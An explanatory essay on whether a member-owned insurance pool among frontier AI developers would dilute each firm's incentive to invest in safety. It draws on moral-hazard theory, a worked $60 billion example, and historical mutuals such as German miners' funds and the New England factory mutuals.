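# Mutual insurance among AI developers: would sharing catastrophic losses weaken their safety effort?

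## What a member-owned insurance pool is and how AI developers are insured now

A mutual insurer is an insurance company owned by its policyholders. The members pay premiums into a common fund, which pays for accidents that any one of them causes. The members share any surplus and make up any shortfall. Shipowners, nuclear power companies, law firms and factory owners have run such pools, some for well over a century. Several writers on AI policy now want one for the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because commercial insurers are unlikely to cover the worst accidents those models could cause.

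If five AI companies agree to pay for one another's disasters, each may take less care to avoid one. Economists use the word care for whatever a firm spends or gives up to make accidents less likely or less severe. For an AI developer the largest item may be time, because a model that sits in testing for two extra months earns nothing while a competitor's model is on sale. A firm's stake is the money it would itself lose if it caused an accident, and the larger the stake, the more reason it has to take care. A pool shifts part of each member's stake onto its rivals. Care need not fall, though, because a pool can also inspect its members, charge the careless ones more and turn some applicants away.

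### One policy year

In a hypothetical example, five developers set up a mutual, and each pays a premium of $200 million in January, so the pool starts the year with $1 billion. Its staff, offices and inspectors cost $50 million. The policy has a retention of $100 million, which means a member pays the first $100 million of any loss before the pool contributes.

In April a system that developer A built corrupts the records of a hospital chain, and A owes $500 million in damages. A pays its retention and the pool pays the other $400 million. No other member has a known accident by the end of December. But some harm is discovered late and some lawsuits take years, so the managers set aside a reserve of $250 million for claims that are still open or not yet made. That leaves $300 million, which the members can either keep in the pool as a cushion for later years or share out, with each getting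 back $60 million.

If A had avoided the accident, the pool would have had $700 million to share, or $140 million a member. The accident therefore cost A $180 million, made up of its $100 million retention and $80 million of surplus it would otherwise have received. Each of its four competitors also lost $80 million, though they did not cause the accident. Without insurance, A would have lost the full $500 million. The pool therefore reduces A's loss from this accident by almost two thirds, before counting any rise in its premium the following year or any action the other members take against it.

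In a worse year, the members, as owners, must cover the pool's shortfall. Suppose the damages come to $2.6 billion. A pays its $100 million and the pool owes the other $2.5 billion, but after running costs and the same reserve it has only $700 million available. The managers then charge each of the five members $360 million as a retrospective premium, a further payment after the loss has occurred. (Insurers also call this an assessment, and shipowners' mutuals call it a supplementary call.) If the accident has bankrupted A by then, the other four must pay $450 million each. A real pool would write a limit into its policies, above which the member would have to cover the damages itself, and it would probably also cap how much it could charge members after a loss.

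### What changes when the members own the insurer

An investor-owned insurer would have sold A much the same policy, but its shareholders would keep the profit in a quiet year and absorb the loss in a terrible one. Policyholders that had paid their premiums would owe nothing more. A's competitors would have had little reason to care about A's accident unless it led the insurer to raise prices for the whole industry. In a mutual, they have a direct reason to care because each of them insures A as well as buying cover from the pool.

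A pure captive is an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Large firms use captives to build up funds for their own losses and to buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) directly. The money stays within the corporate group, so a pure captive doesn't spread losses among competitors, and the parent's stake in avoiding them is roughly unchanged. A captive with several unrelated parents, called a group captive, works as a small mutual.

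Governments can also set up a compensation fund by statute and finance it through taxes or an industry levy. Such a fund can pay victims quickly, and the statute can require every firm to contribute. But because the firms do not own the fund, they get no surplus back after a safe year and cannot vote to expel a reckless competitor. If the levy is flat, a firm that spends heavily on safety also pays the same as one that spends nothing on it.

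### Four terms from the economics of insurance

Moral hazard is the fall in care that occurs when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver whose policy will replace a stolen car in full has less reason to pay for a locked garage. Sceptics of using insurance to regulate AI argue, in the Institute for Law & AI's summary, that insurance produces moral hazard by default. To counter it, insurers can require a client to meet safety standards before offering cover, audit the client afterwards, charge a risk-based premium that rises and falls with the client's own expected losses, or refuse a claim that arose from gross negligence. All of these depend on the insurer telling careful clients from careless ones, which is hard even with car drivers.

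A retention, the $100 million that A paid first in the example, is a cruder remedy that needs no such knowledge. A homeowner who must pay the first $1,000 of any water damage will probably fix a dripping pipe. But once a firm has paid its $100 million, it pays nothing more under the retention even if the damage then grows tenfold. A retention therefore does more to discourage accidents than to make firms limit the size of large ones.

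Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier firms to join an insurance pool, and of safer ones to stay out, when all pay a similar price. If a health insurer charges every adult the same premium, healthy people in their twenties tend to drop out, and the premium for those who remain goes up. A national health insurer can survive losing many such customers, but a five-member pool that loses one member loses a fifth of its funds, and the member who leaves is quite possibly one of the safer ones.

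The fourth term, judgment-proof, describes a firm that cannot pay the full damages it owes, so its victims bear the rest. An uninsured driver with no savings loses about as much by causing a $100,000 injury as by causing a $1 million one, because either would lead to bankruptcy. A judgment-proof firm likewise stands to lose less than the harm it could cause. If an insurer covers the full damages and can set a premium that properly reflects the risk, the firm pays in advance for damages it would otherwise have escaped. Insurance can then increase care. The effect of a pool on developers therefore depends on what they would do without it, so their current insurance matters.

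### Insurers' retreat from AI

The fullest recent account is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from insurers, brokers and universities, and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its lead author works for a company that sets standards for AI agents and has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and most of the contributors did not commit themselves to every claim in it. The report deals mainly with businesses that use AI agents, which plan and take actions with little human supervision. According to the report, as of March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to the risks of such agents was in policies that do not mention AI, and insurers had neither measured nor priced that exposure.

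Insurers have begun to exclude AI from standard business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, filed clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, the standard cover a business buys against claims for injury and property damage. The clauses took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed their own exclusions. US regulators had approved over 80 percent of such forms by the time Trout and colleagues wrote. A few specialist firms sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but their limits reach only $50 million, roughly a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest corporate users will want. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats the withdrawal as a problem for economic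 policy and proposes four government measures to establish a market for AI insurance.

AI risk is hard to insure partly because insurers prefer to cover many similar, independent customers whose chance of loss they can calculate from past losses. AI changes too fast for past losses to predict future ones well. The length of task that an agent can complete unaided has been doubling roughly every four months, so loss records are out of date by the time an actuary has enough of them. The customers are also not independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80 percent of the market for the models that businesses build on, and a defect in one model could produce correlated losses, meaning that many policyholders suffer losses at once from the same cause. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a faulty model, at least for now. If an insurer does so,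 a customer who suffers such a loss is not covered for it and has a strong reason to sue the developer.

### The developers' own cover

These exclusions mostly concern companies that use AI. Frontier developers face a related problem, which is that their potential losses may be too large to insure. The best public evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public. The company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also doubted insurers' expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*) and disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig,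 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from investors who later claim they weren't told. Nolan counted about 94 pages of threats to the business in Anthropic's filing, and saying that something "may" happen commits the company to very little. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, closely read the parts that seemed relevant and concluded that the company had played the dangers down. The warning about capacity also agrees with what insurance specialists say. Trout and colleagues think that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their means, and that private markets can hardly insure losses above roughly $50 billion.

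Insurance falls short for losses well below that level. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case with authors, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, noted that its insurance did not pay the full amount. According to the same filing, the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, and insurance for its directors and officers is getting more expensive. The settlement is imperfect evidence about insurance for accidents, because liability policies commonly restrict cover for copyright claims for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI is a more relevant example. It had been unable to buy enough insurance for emerging AI risks to cover the lawsuits it might face, according to a 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by EconoFact.

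The remaining option is self-insurance, which means holding money to pay one's own losses. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' funds for this, according to EconoFact, and Semafor reported in October 2025 that part of Anthropic's settlement would come from its own money. Semafor compared the shortage of insurance with the early years of insurance against computer breaches, when insurers lost heavily, then raised premiums and narrowed their coverage. If AI follows that course, commercial cover for mid-sized losses will return at higher premiums, but the comparison gives no reason to expect cover for catastrophes.

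A self-insured developer has a large stake in avoiding losses, but only up to what it can pay. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, so it could pay for another settlement like the one it reached with authors many times over, and it would bear the full cost. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The worst accidents might cost far more than it has. Trout and colleagues list AI-assisted bioterrorism among the risks that experts and developers warn about, and they put the direct health-related losses of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion, over seventy times Anthropic's cash. The company could also lose its future profits, which are worth much more than its cash, but no plausible valuation of them would make up the difference.

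So the effect of pooling depends on the size of the loss. A rich developer without insurance would bear nearly all of a loss of a few billion dollars, and pooling would remove a large part of its financial stake in avoiding the accident. If the loss were in the trillions, the developer couldn't pay the full damages even with a pool, because any pool that five companies could afford would cover only a small fraction of them.

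Taking care can also hurt a developer's business. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or abandon a model if its tests call for more work, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, EconoTimes reported. Critics of a pool worry that a developer will be tempted to avoid such delays if others will pay for most of the damage from an accident.

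### The turn to liability in October 2026

Liability insurance is worth buying only if courts will make the buyer pay damages. In October 2026, it became clearer how much the US government wanted to rely on lawsuits as a check on AI companies. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both favoured holding developers financially responsible under existing law, which they thought would work better than new rules. President Trump rejected new safeguards and said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force told companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

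Legal experts told Eastland that existing product liability and cybersecurity statutes may not be strong enough for the federal government to use in this way. There are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does damage, or how careful a developer has to be. The customer who deploys a model also shapes its behaviour, and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

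A developer that expects to win most lawsuits has little at stake whether or not it is insured, so it has little reason to join a pool. If courts start to award large damages, membership becomes more attractive. It also matters more whether membership weakens the effect of those damages on safety effort, since the administration is relying on damages instead of rules.

### Proposals for a pool

No mutual insurer owned by frontier AI developers appears to exist. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues wrote that somebody would still have to build one, and that four ideas for covering an AI catastrophe needed further work.

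Their first idea is the mutual itself, a not-for-profit group captive through which frontier developers would insure one another against catastrophe. It would be modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that American nuclear power companies own. Membership could be voluntary or required by law. A second proposal, residual liability, would make the other firms in the industry pay any damages that the responsible firm could not. A third would copy American nuclear law, with commercial insurers paying first, the developers collectively paying next and the government acting as a backstop. Trout and colleagues also discuss catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in outside capital and could supplement a pool, but investors would first need someone to assess the developers'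 risks.

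## The case that sharing losses weakens each developer's safety effort

Critics of a pool argue that a developer that delays a release for more testing bears the whole cost of the delay, but saves only its own share of the damages if the testing prevents an accident. If N members split damages equally, that share is 1/N. In a pool of five, each dollar of damage that a member prevents saves it 20 cents and saves its four competitors the other 80. The member will therefore skip any precaution that prevents less than five dollars of expected damage for each dollar it costs, although the five firms together would gain from any precaution that prevents more than one dollar.

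Economists have studied this problem in insurance since Kenneth Arrow's 1963 work. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, explain that it would disappear if a policy could list every precaution the customer had to take. But car insurers cannot specify how attentive a driver must be. Similarly, a pool could require a developer to run a particular test before each release, but it could hardly specify how seriously the staff should take an ambiguous result.

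Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) contains a more general version of the argument. Team members can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort, as described in *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), Border's notes on Holmström's proof. For a member to work as hard as the team would like, he would have to receive the full value of what his extra effort produced. Five members cannot each receive 100 percent of the gain, because their shares have to add up to 100 percent. Holmström proved that no sharing rule gives every member this incentive as long as the members divide exactly what they produce.

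In theory, the pool could solve this by making its members pay more in total than the accident cost. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that such a contract can get the right effort from members who are indifferent to risk, though generally not from members who dislike it. In a five-member pool, every member would have to pay $60 billion after a $60 billion accident. They would pay $300 billion in all, and the extra $240 billion would have to go to somebody outside the pool. A mutual that returns its surplus to its members cannot do this, and it is hard to imagine five companies agreeing to it.

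Holmström's result applies only partly to a pool, because people will usually know whose model caused an accident. The pool can then make that member pay more than the others. But if agents from several developers interact and nobody can tell whose agent was at fault, the members are in the same position as Holmström's team.

### Five developers and a $60 billion accident

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of any real risk. Five identical developers can each pay up to $40 billion in damages. An accident costs $60 billion, and at most one happens in a year. A developer that spends nothing on safety has a 5 percent chance of causing the accident in a given year, and every $500 million of yearly safety spending cuts that chance by about 63 percent. If x is the spending in billions of dollars, the probability is

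p(x) = 5% × exp(−x/0.5).

A developer with a stake of S billion dollars chooses x to make the sum of its safety spending and its expected loss, x + p(x)S, as small as possible. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses the same expression for someone without insurance, whose stake is the harm or his total assets, whichever is smaller. The developer stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar, which happens at

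x = 0.5 ln(0.05S/0.5).

The chance of an accident is then 0.5/S, so doubling the stake halves the chance. If the stake is $10 billion or less, even the first dollar of safety spending doesn't pay for itself, so the developer spends nothing.

| Arrangement | Stake of the developer that causes the accident | Safety spending per developer, per year | Chance that a given developer causes an accident in a year |
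|---|---|---|---|
| Pool splits the loss equally | $12bn | $0.09bn | 4.2% |
| Member pays a $10bn retention, pool splits the rest equally | $20bn | $0.35bn | 2.5% |
| No pool | $40bn | $0.69bn | 1.25% |
| Rivals pay only the excess over $40bn | $40bn | $0.69bn | 1.25% |
| Risk-based premium on observed care, or care that members jointly agree and enforce | $60bn | $0.90bn | 0.83% |

Under the equal split, each developer is more than three times as likely to cause an accident as it would be without a pool. For the whole industry, the chance of an accident in a given year rises from about 6 percent to about 21 percent. With the $10 billion retention, the developer at fault pays the first $10 billion plus a fifth of the remaining $50 billion. This makes accidents less likely than under the equal split, but still twice as likely as without a pool.

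A larger retention would help more. With a $35 billion retention, the developer at fault would pay $40 billion in total and each rival $5 billion, the same split as if the rivals paid only the excess. The stake would then be as large as it was without a pool. But the developer at fault would still lose everything it could have lost on its own, so the arrangement would protect victims and do little for that developer.

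If identical firms can pay the damages between them, an equal split never gives each firm a larger stake than it had alone. When five firms can jointly pay for an accident, each can pay at least a fifth of it alone, and under the equal split the firm at fault pays only a fifth. To do better than having no pool, the members need to know how much care each one takes. They can then charge careless members more, or agree on a level of care and enforce it. Either way, each developer acts as if it would bear the full $60 billion.

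How much a pool can gain or lose depends on how rich its members are. Without a pool, safety spending and expected damage together come to $1.44 billion a year per developer. The equal split raises this total to $2.59 billion, while the best arrangement lowers it only to $1.40 billion, so the equal split adds over twenty times as much as the best arrangement saves. If each developer could pay only $12 billion, the possible gain would exceed the possible harm. The equal split would change nothing, because each firm's stake would be $12 billion with or without the pool, and a pool that observed its members' care would cut the chance of an accident from 4.2 percent to 0.83 percent.

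A developer that could pay all $60 billion alone, as Anthropic could from its cash on hand, would already have the full financial stake in preventing the loss. Pooling could only reduce that stake or leave it unchanged.

### Larger pools and less care

The imbalance grows as members join. Two developers that split the loss equally would each have $30 billion at stake and a 1.7 percent chance of causing an accident. With three members the chance is 2.5 percent, and with four it is 3.3 percent. With six, each member's stake falls to $10 billion, safety spending stops, and the chance returns to 5 percent.

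Lee and Ligon proved a similar result in 2001 for pools of people who dislike risk. As a pool gains members, each member puts less effort into preventing losses, and that effort approaches zero in a very large pool. The proof requires, roughly, that an extra dollar loses value more and more slowly as a person gets richer.

Lee and Ligon also found that members of a mutual pool take some care even when the pool pays every claim in full, because as owners they still bear a share of their own losses. By contrast, a customer with full cover from an investor-owned insurer, at a premium that does not depend on care, has no financial reason to take any. In the example, five developers with such policies would spend nothing on safety.

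Investor-owned insurers usually keep customers from cutting back on effort by covering only part of a loss, and they can then produce more effort than a mutual that covers all of it. Barigozzi, Bourlès and colleagues (2011) simulated both kinds of insurer in *Risk-sharing with self-insurance*, for customers who each had a 30 percent chance of a loss and could reduce its size through effort. The best policy from an investor-owned insurer left about 30 percent of each loss with the customer. It produced more effort than a four-member mutual that paid claims in full and whose members each chose their own level of effort. In a mutual with 4,500 members, effort was practically zero.

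By the published figures, the four members put in about an eighth as much effort when each decided alone as they would have if they had decided together. Solving the paper's equation gives about a quarter, so the published figure may contain an error, but the gap is large either way. Barigozzi and colleagues also found that an agreement to take more care holds only if the pool is small enough and its members deal with one another repeatedly. Each member gains by leaving the care to others, so someone has to notice when a member stops taking care.

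A retention can make up for the size of the pool. von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size*, calculate the effective share of its own loss that a member bears. If the member retains a fraction α of every loss and the n members split the rest equally, the effective share is

α + (1 − α)/n.

For a member of a five-firm pool to bear a third of its own loss, it must retain about 17 percent and bear the rest of that third through its ownership of the pool. In a pool of fifty, it must retain 32 percent, because it bears almost nothing through its ownership. When members are risk-averse, the effective share usually has to be a little higher in a large pool too, since the pool protects them from the worst outcomes and so makes them fear an accident less.

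With retentions adjusted in this way, von Bieberstein and colleagues proved that members are always better off in a larger pool, ignoring running costs. This is a serious reply to the claim that moral hazard must keep mutuals small, but it concerns only the welfare of members, who are the only people the losses hurt in the model. The researchers warn in their conclusion that if members' activities harm outsiders, society may do better to limit the size of the pool so that members take more care. That warning applies to AI developers because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders.

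The form of the retention also matters. Parra and Winter report that when care affects only whether an accident happens, the best policy makes the customer pay the first part of any loss. When care affects only how bad the accident is, the best policy looks almost the opposite, with the insurer paying small losses in full and large ones in part. A developer's precautions affect both. Testing might stop a model from attacking a hospital's records, and a quick way to shut the model down might limit the attack to one hospital. A pool would probably need to charge the member at fault a retention plus a percentage of all damage above it. The equal split in the example already charges that member 20 percent of the damage above the retention, which is better than nothing, but the other members still pay 80 percent.

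### When the insurer can observe care

Most of this argument holds only if the pool does not know how careful its members are. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analyzed insurance with and without this knowledge separately. An insurer has to leave some of the loss with the customer if it cannot observe care, but may charge a risk-based premium instead if it can.

In the example, a pool that could see each developer's safety spending would charge a yearly premium equal to the expected damage, p(x) × $60 billion. A developer that spent $0.90 billion on safety would pay $0.5 billion. If it cut its spending to $0.09 billion, it would save about $0.8 billion, but its premium would rise by $2 billion. The developer therefore behaves as if $60 billion were at stake, although it has only $40 billion to lose, because it pays for the risk in yearly amounts it can afford before any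 accident happens.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied this to judgment-proof firms. He found that without insurance, firms with very few assets take no care, and above some level of assets, care increases with what they have to lose. If the law makes every firm buy full insurance and insurers can observe care, firms take the efficient amount, which minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. If insurers cannot observe care, firms take none.

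He gives the example of an electric utility that has $200 million in assets and could cause a nuclear accident costing $1 billion. Without insurance, it has $200 million to lose, which may be enough to make it train its operators well and inspect the plant often. Suppose the law requires it to buy a $1 billion policy, to make it responsible for the whole loss. If the insurer cannot tell good training from bad, the utility could have less reason to prevent an accident than it had without insurance, and may stop paying for good training.

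In 2005, Shavell added a smaller effect, which is that paying the premium leaves a firm with less to lose. For example, someone with $100,000 who pays $10,000 for insurance has at most $90,000 at stake. He concluded that when insurers cannot observe how careful firms are, requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring insurance. The asset requirement keeps out firms with little to lose and does not weaken the incentives of those it lets in, but it also keeps out some firms whose activity would have been worth the risk.

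These results concern ordinary insurers, and a mutual's effects would be somewhat less extreme in either direction. Its members keep a fifth of their own losses, so they do not give up on safety entirely even if nobody can observe their care. And a pool of competitors may find it awkward to charge one member several times as much as another, even with good evidence. As with an ordinary insurer, a mutual that can measure safety could improve on the developers' current incentives, but one that can't will probably worsen them unless the retention is very large.

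Developers also have less reason to join the good version of the pool. A firm with $40 billion that buys $60 billion of cover pays a third of its premium for damages it would otherwise avoid paying by going bankrupt. In the example, a member pays about $1.4 billion a year for care and premiums, while its care and expected losses outside the pool would cost about $1.2 billion. Shavell's 1986 model has the same feature, and its firms that are indifferent to risk never buy insurance unless the law requires it.

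The liability rule can make the damage from pooling worse. The table is based on strict liability, under which a developer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell showed that negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care, since the firm can avoid liability by meeting the standard.

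If courts in the example demanded the efficient $0.90 billion of safety spending, a developer would comply whenever it stood to lose more than about $22 billion in an accident. Without a pool, all five would comply, and each would have a 0.83 percent chance of causing an accident. Under the equal split, each would stand to lose only $12 billion and would find it cheaper to ignore the standard and spend $0.09 billion. Pooling would then make accidents five times as likely. A pool could prevent this by refusing to cover negligent members, if it could prove the negligence. But with so few precedents, neither courts nor pools yet have a clear standard to apply.

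### The German miners' sickness funds

Evidence on how members of real mutuals behave comes from German miners, who insured themselves against sickness and accidents through funds called *Knappschaften*. Miners and mine owners both contributed, and the funds paid a daily benefit to members who were too ill to work. Officials complained that some miners invented illnesses and that others stayed at home after they had recovered. Many officials blamed the growth of the funds, reasoning that a man in a small fund would be cheating people he knew.

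Guinnane and Streb (2011), in *Moral Hazard in a Mutual Health Insurance System*, tested these complaints on the yearly reports of 78 funds in Prussia and Bavaria between 1867 and 1914 (2,241 observations). Every miner had to belong to his fund, so adverse selection cannot explain the results. Guinnane and Streb compared each fund with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as more dangerous mines in one region. Funds also cut sick pay when claims rose, which can make generous benefits look as if they reduce sickness. To correct for this, they used the owners' contribution per member to isolate changes in sick pay that were not a response to claims.

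The clearest results came from the funds growing faster than the median. In these funds, when the owners' share of costs rose by 1 percent, the number of sick days per member rose by about 0.21 percent. On average the owners paid 43 percent of the costs and a member took 7.4 sick days a year, so an increase of ten percentage points in the owners' share went with a little over a third of a day more sick leave per member each year.

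The effects of size were smaller. Sick days rose by about 0.05 percent for each 1 percent increase in the number of workers at a mine, and by 0.02 percent for each 1 percent increase in the membership of the whole fund, though the second estimate is statistically weak. More generous sick pay had no detectable effect on total sick days in these funds, but reported sick days rose by about 7 percent after an 1887 law forced many funds to pay higher benefits for longer. Most of the estimates for the slower-growing funds were too imprecise to interpret.

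A second test compared claims for bruises, which doctors could see, with claims for rheumatism, for which they often had to take the patient's word. If miners were honest, a change in sick pay should have affected both kinds of claim similarly. In data from 1867 to 1884, rheumatism claims rose relative to bruise claims when sick pay went up. The effect was strong in the slow-growing funds and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the others. Guinnane and Streb warn that these estimates are fragile, but a simpler comparison points in the same direction. In the Upper Silesian fund, which officially treated all sick members in a hospital, about 5 members in 100 reported rheumatism each year, compared with 27 in 100 in the Clausthal district. The hospital rule made it harder to fake an illness and also less pleasant to report a real one, so the gap probably overstates the cheating.

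The 1/N argument does not explain these results by itself. The average fund had about 4,000 members, so a miner who stayed at home bore a negligible part of the cost whether the owners paid a third of it or half. It seems more likely that miners felt freer to draw on the fund when less of the money came from their workmates. Doubling the membership could hardly weaken an incentive that was already so small, so the small effect of fund size is weak evidence that an AI pool would do little harm to safety effort. A developer that joins four others goes from bearing all of a loss it can afford to bearing a fifth of it.

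The comparison is also weak because the miners were mainly tempted to claim too much, whereas the worry about developers is that they will not do enough to prevent losses. A developer has nothing obvious to gain from falsely claiming a catastrophe. Still, the funds show that members of a mutual behave differently depending on who pays, and that loyalty to the other members did not prevent this even in a trade known for its solidarity.

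### What the example leaves out

The developers in the example lose only what they pay in damages. A real developer that caused a disaster would also lose customers, and a pool would not normally cover that loss. The larger a developer's uninsured losses, the less a pool can weaken its safety effort. If damage to its reputation cost it another $30 billion, for example, the chance of an accident would be 0.7 percent without a pool and 1.2 percent under the equal split. Pooling would then make an accident 1.7 times as likely, instead of 3.3 times.

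Criminal liability has a similar effect. Shavell suggested in 1986 that the threat of prison could make people take care when their assets were too small for damages to deter them, although criminal punishment is expensive for society. Executives could still go to prison even if a pool paid their company's damages. How much this matters depends on whether prosecutors would bring such cases and could prove them.

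The risk of losing the business gives a developer a reason to be careful, and the pool reduces that risk. In the example, an uninsured developer that causes a $60 billion accident goes bankrupt, and its founders and managers lose the company along with its money. Under the equal split, it pays $12 billion and stays in business. If the people in charge value the company's survival for its own sake, they stand to lose more than $40 billion without a pool, and the table understates how much of that potential loss the pool removes.

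In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which favors a mutual for frontier developers, Trout (2025) argues that these companies are in an existential race for market share. Such a race makes safety more expensive. In the example, if every dollar spent on safety also cost a developer a dollar in sales lost to faster rivals, the chance of an accident without a pool would double to 2.5 percent. Under the equal split, developers would spend nothing on safety, and the chance would be 5 percent. Trout concludes that a good insurer would have more carelessness to correct, but it also follows that a bad one would reduce care further in an industry that already takes too little.

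The 1/N argument also leaves out the effect of a race, in which a developer cares about its position relative to its rivals and so is not indifferent to their losses. Under the equal split, an accident costs each of the five developers $12 billion, so the damages don't put the one that caused it any further behind the others.

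## The case that owning the insurer strengthens safety effort

Supporters of a mutual accept that sharing losses weakens each member's own incentive to take care. But they argue that members also own the insurer that inspects them, and gain as a group from every accident it prevents. If the insurer requires enough extra care, it can more than offset the weaker incentive. Insurance theory and the history of a group of insurers that New England mill owners founded in the nineteenth century give this claim some support.

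### What ownership changes

An ordinary insurer's shareholders and customers have conflicting interests. Once the customers have paid, the shareholders gain if the company disputes claims or takes risks with its reserves. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1985 that customers have often formed mutuals to escape this conflict. He argued that mutuals also form in property and liability insurance partly because firms in one trade may be able to tell that they are safer than average when an outside insurer cannot.

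Ownership also determines who profits from prevention. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million on research that makes every factory in a trade safer and cuts yearly claims by $30 million. If several investor-owned insurers compete for those factories, they will soon have to lower their premiums, and the one that paid for the research may never recover the cost. In a mutual, the members receive the $30 million as lower premiums or surplus. This gives them a reason to pay for prevention jointly, though it does not solve the 1/N problem for a member's own precautions.

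Smith and Stutzer (1995), in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, used historical evidence and a formal model to explain why people founded mutual insurers and banks. They concluded that mutuals were an efficient response to moral hazard and to aggregate uncertainty, the risk of a bad year that hits the whole group. Because a mutual's members make up its shortfalls and share its surpluses, what each member pays for insurance depends on the group's losses, including the member's own.

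In an earlier model, from 1990, Smith and Stutzer showed that policies of this kind can also sort customers, because accepting one reveals something about the customer's own risk. According to Barigozzi and colleagues, adding moral hazard to the model did not change its findings. Smith and Stutzer also argued that gaps in what the parties know explain mutuals' contracts better than conflicts between owners, managers and customers do. If they are right, the part of Hansmann's argument about knowledge is the stronger part.

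Barigozzi and colleagues report the most favorable result for a small pool. If the members agree on a level of care and keep to it, they can do better than under an investor-owned insurer that pays a fixed percentage of every loss. In the simulations, even a fairly small pool achieved this.

Low capital requirements may also help explain why mutuals were popular. In *Regulation, Capital, and the Evolution of Organizational Form in U.S. Life Insurance*, Zanjani counted the American life insurers founded between 1900 and 1949. Of 138 new mutuals, 114 began where the law let a mutual start with $25,000 or less in cash but required $100,000 or more from an investor-owned company. Where mutuals also needed a lot of cash, they made up less than 4 percent of new companies. Zanjani also tested the common view that mutuals declined because state laws began protecting policyholders from insurers' owners,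 and found that such laws did not generally make new mutuals rarer. Life insurers can do little to prevent deaths, so the study does not directly address safety effort. But it makes the popularity of mutuals poor evidence that ownership makes members careful, so better evidence has to come from what particular mutuals did.

### The New England factory mutuals

In 1835 insurers were raising rates for all mill owners, regardless of their fire records, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*. Zachariah Allen, who owned a woolen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, had installed fire doors and other safety features, and he asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused. Allen then recruited like-minded owners and founded a mutual that accepted only "good risk" factories. It returned any premiums left at the end of a policy term, according to *Our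 history* by FM, the mutual's present-day successor.

One mutual could not bear the loss of an entire factory, so Allen founded a second in 1848, according to the profile *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. Others followed around New England, and owners of large mills divided their insurance among the mutuals. *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) describes in detail how these Factory Mutuals worked. Atkinson had been president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual since 1878, so he wrote as an insider, and he was proud of the mutuals' record.

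The Boston company began in 1850 and had 110 members by the end of the following year. It insured their property for $3.3 million at an average premium of about 1 percent. The mutuals reportedly set their rates at three-quarters of what investor-owned insurers charged for the same property. They did not insure the picker rooms, where machines cleaned raw cotton, because they thought the risk was too high. Each member guaranteed claims by signing notes that promised up to five times its premium in an emergency.

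Until 1878 an officer visited each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before its policy expired, and nobody kept tables of losses by type of mill. Atkinson introduced quarterly inspections, and the mutuals later set up a joint inspection service and shared its cost. Atkinson also sorted the company's past losses into ten classes of property and found that fires had used up over 60 percent of the premiums in one class and only 10 percent in another. The company demanded better protection in the worst classes and charged them more. In 1878 and 1879 it also canceled many policies on mills it could not bring up to standard.

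The most expensive requirement was the automatic sprinkler. A few manufacturers had already installed sprinklers on their own, but some of Atkinson's fellow insurers were skeptical and two firmly opposed them. Atkinson told the insurers that the mutuals must make sprinklers a condition of insurance, whatever the cost. It took ten years to equip more than half the mills and another ten to finish. On average, sprinklers cost about 1 percent of the insured property's value, or roughly one year's premium at 1878 rates.

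The mutuals also investigated why fires started. Atkinson tabulated the causes and found that broken lanterns were a leading one. He could not find a single safe lantern in use in the mills. The company worked with a manufacturer for five years to develop a safe, affordable lantern, and afterwards it had no large loss that it could reasonably blame on a faulty one.

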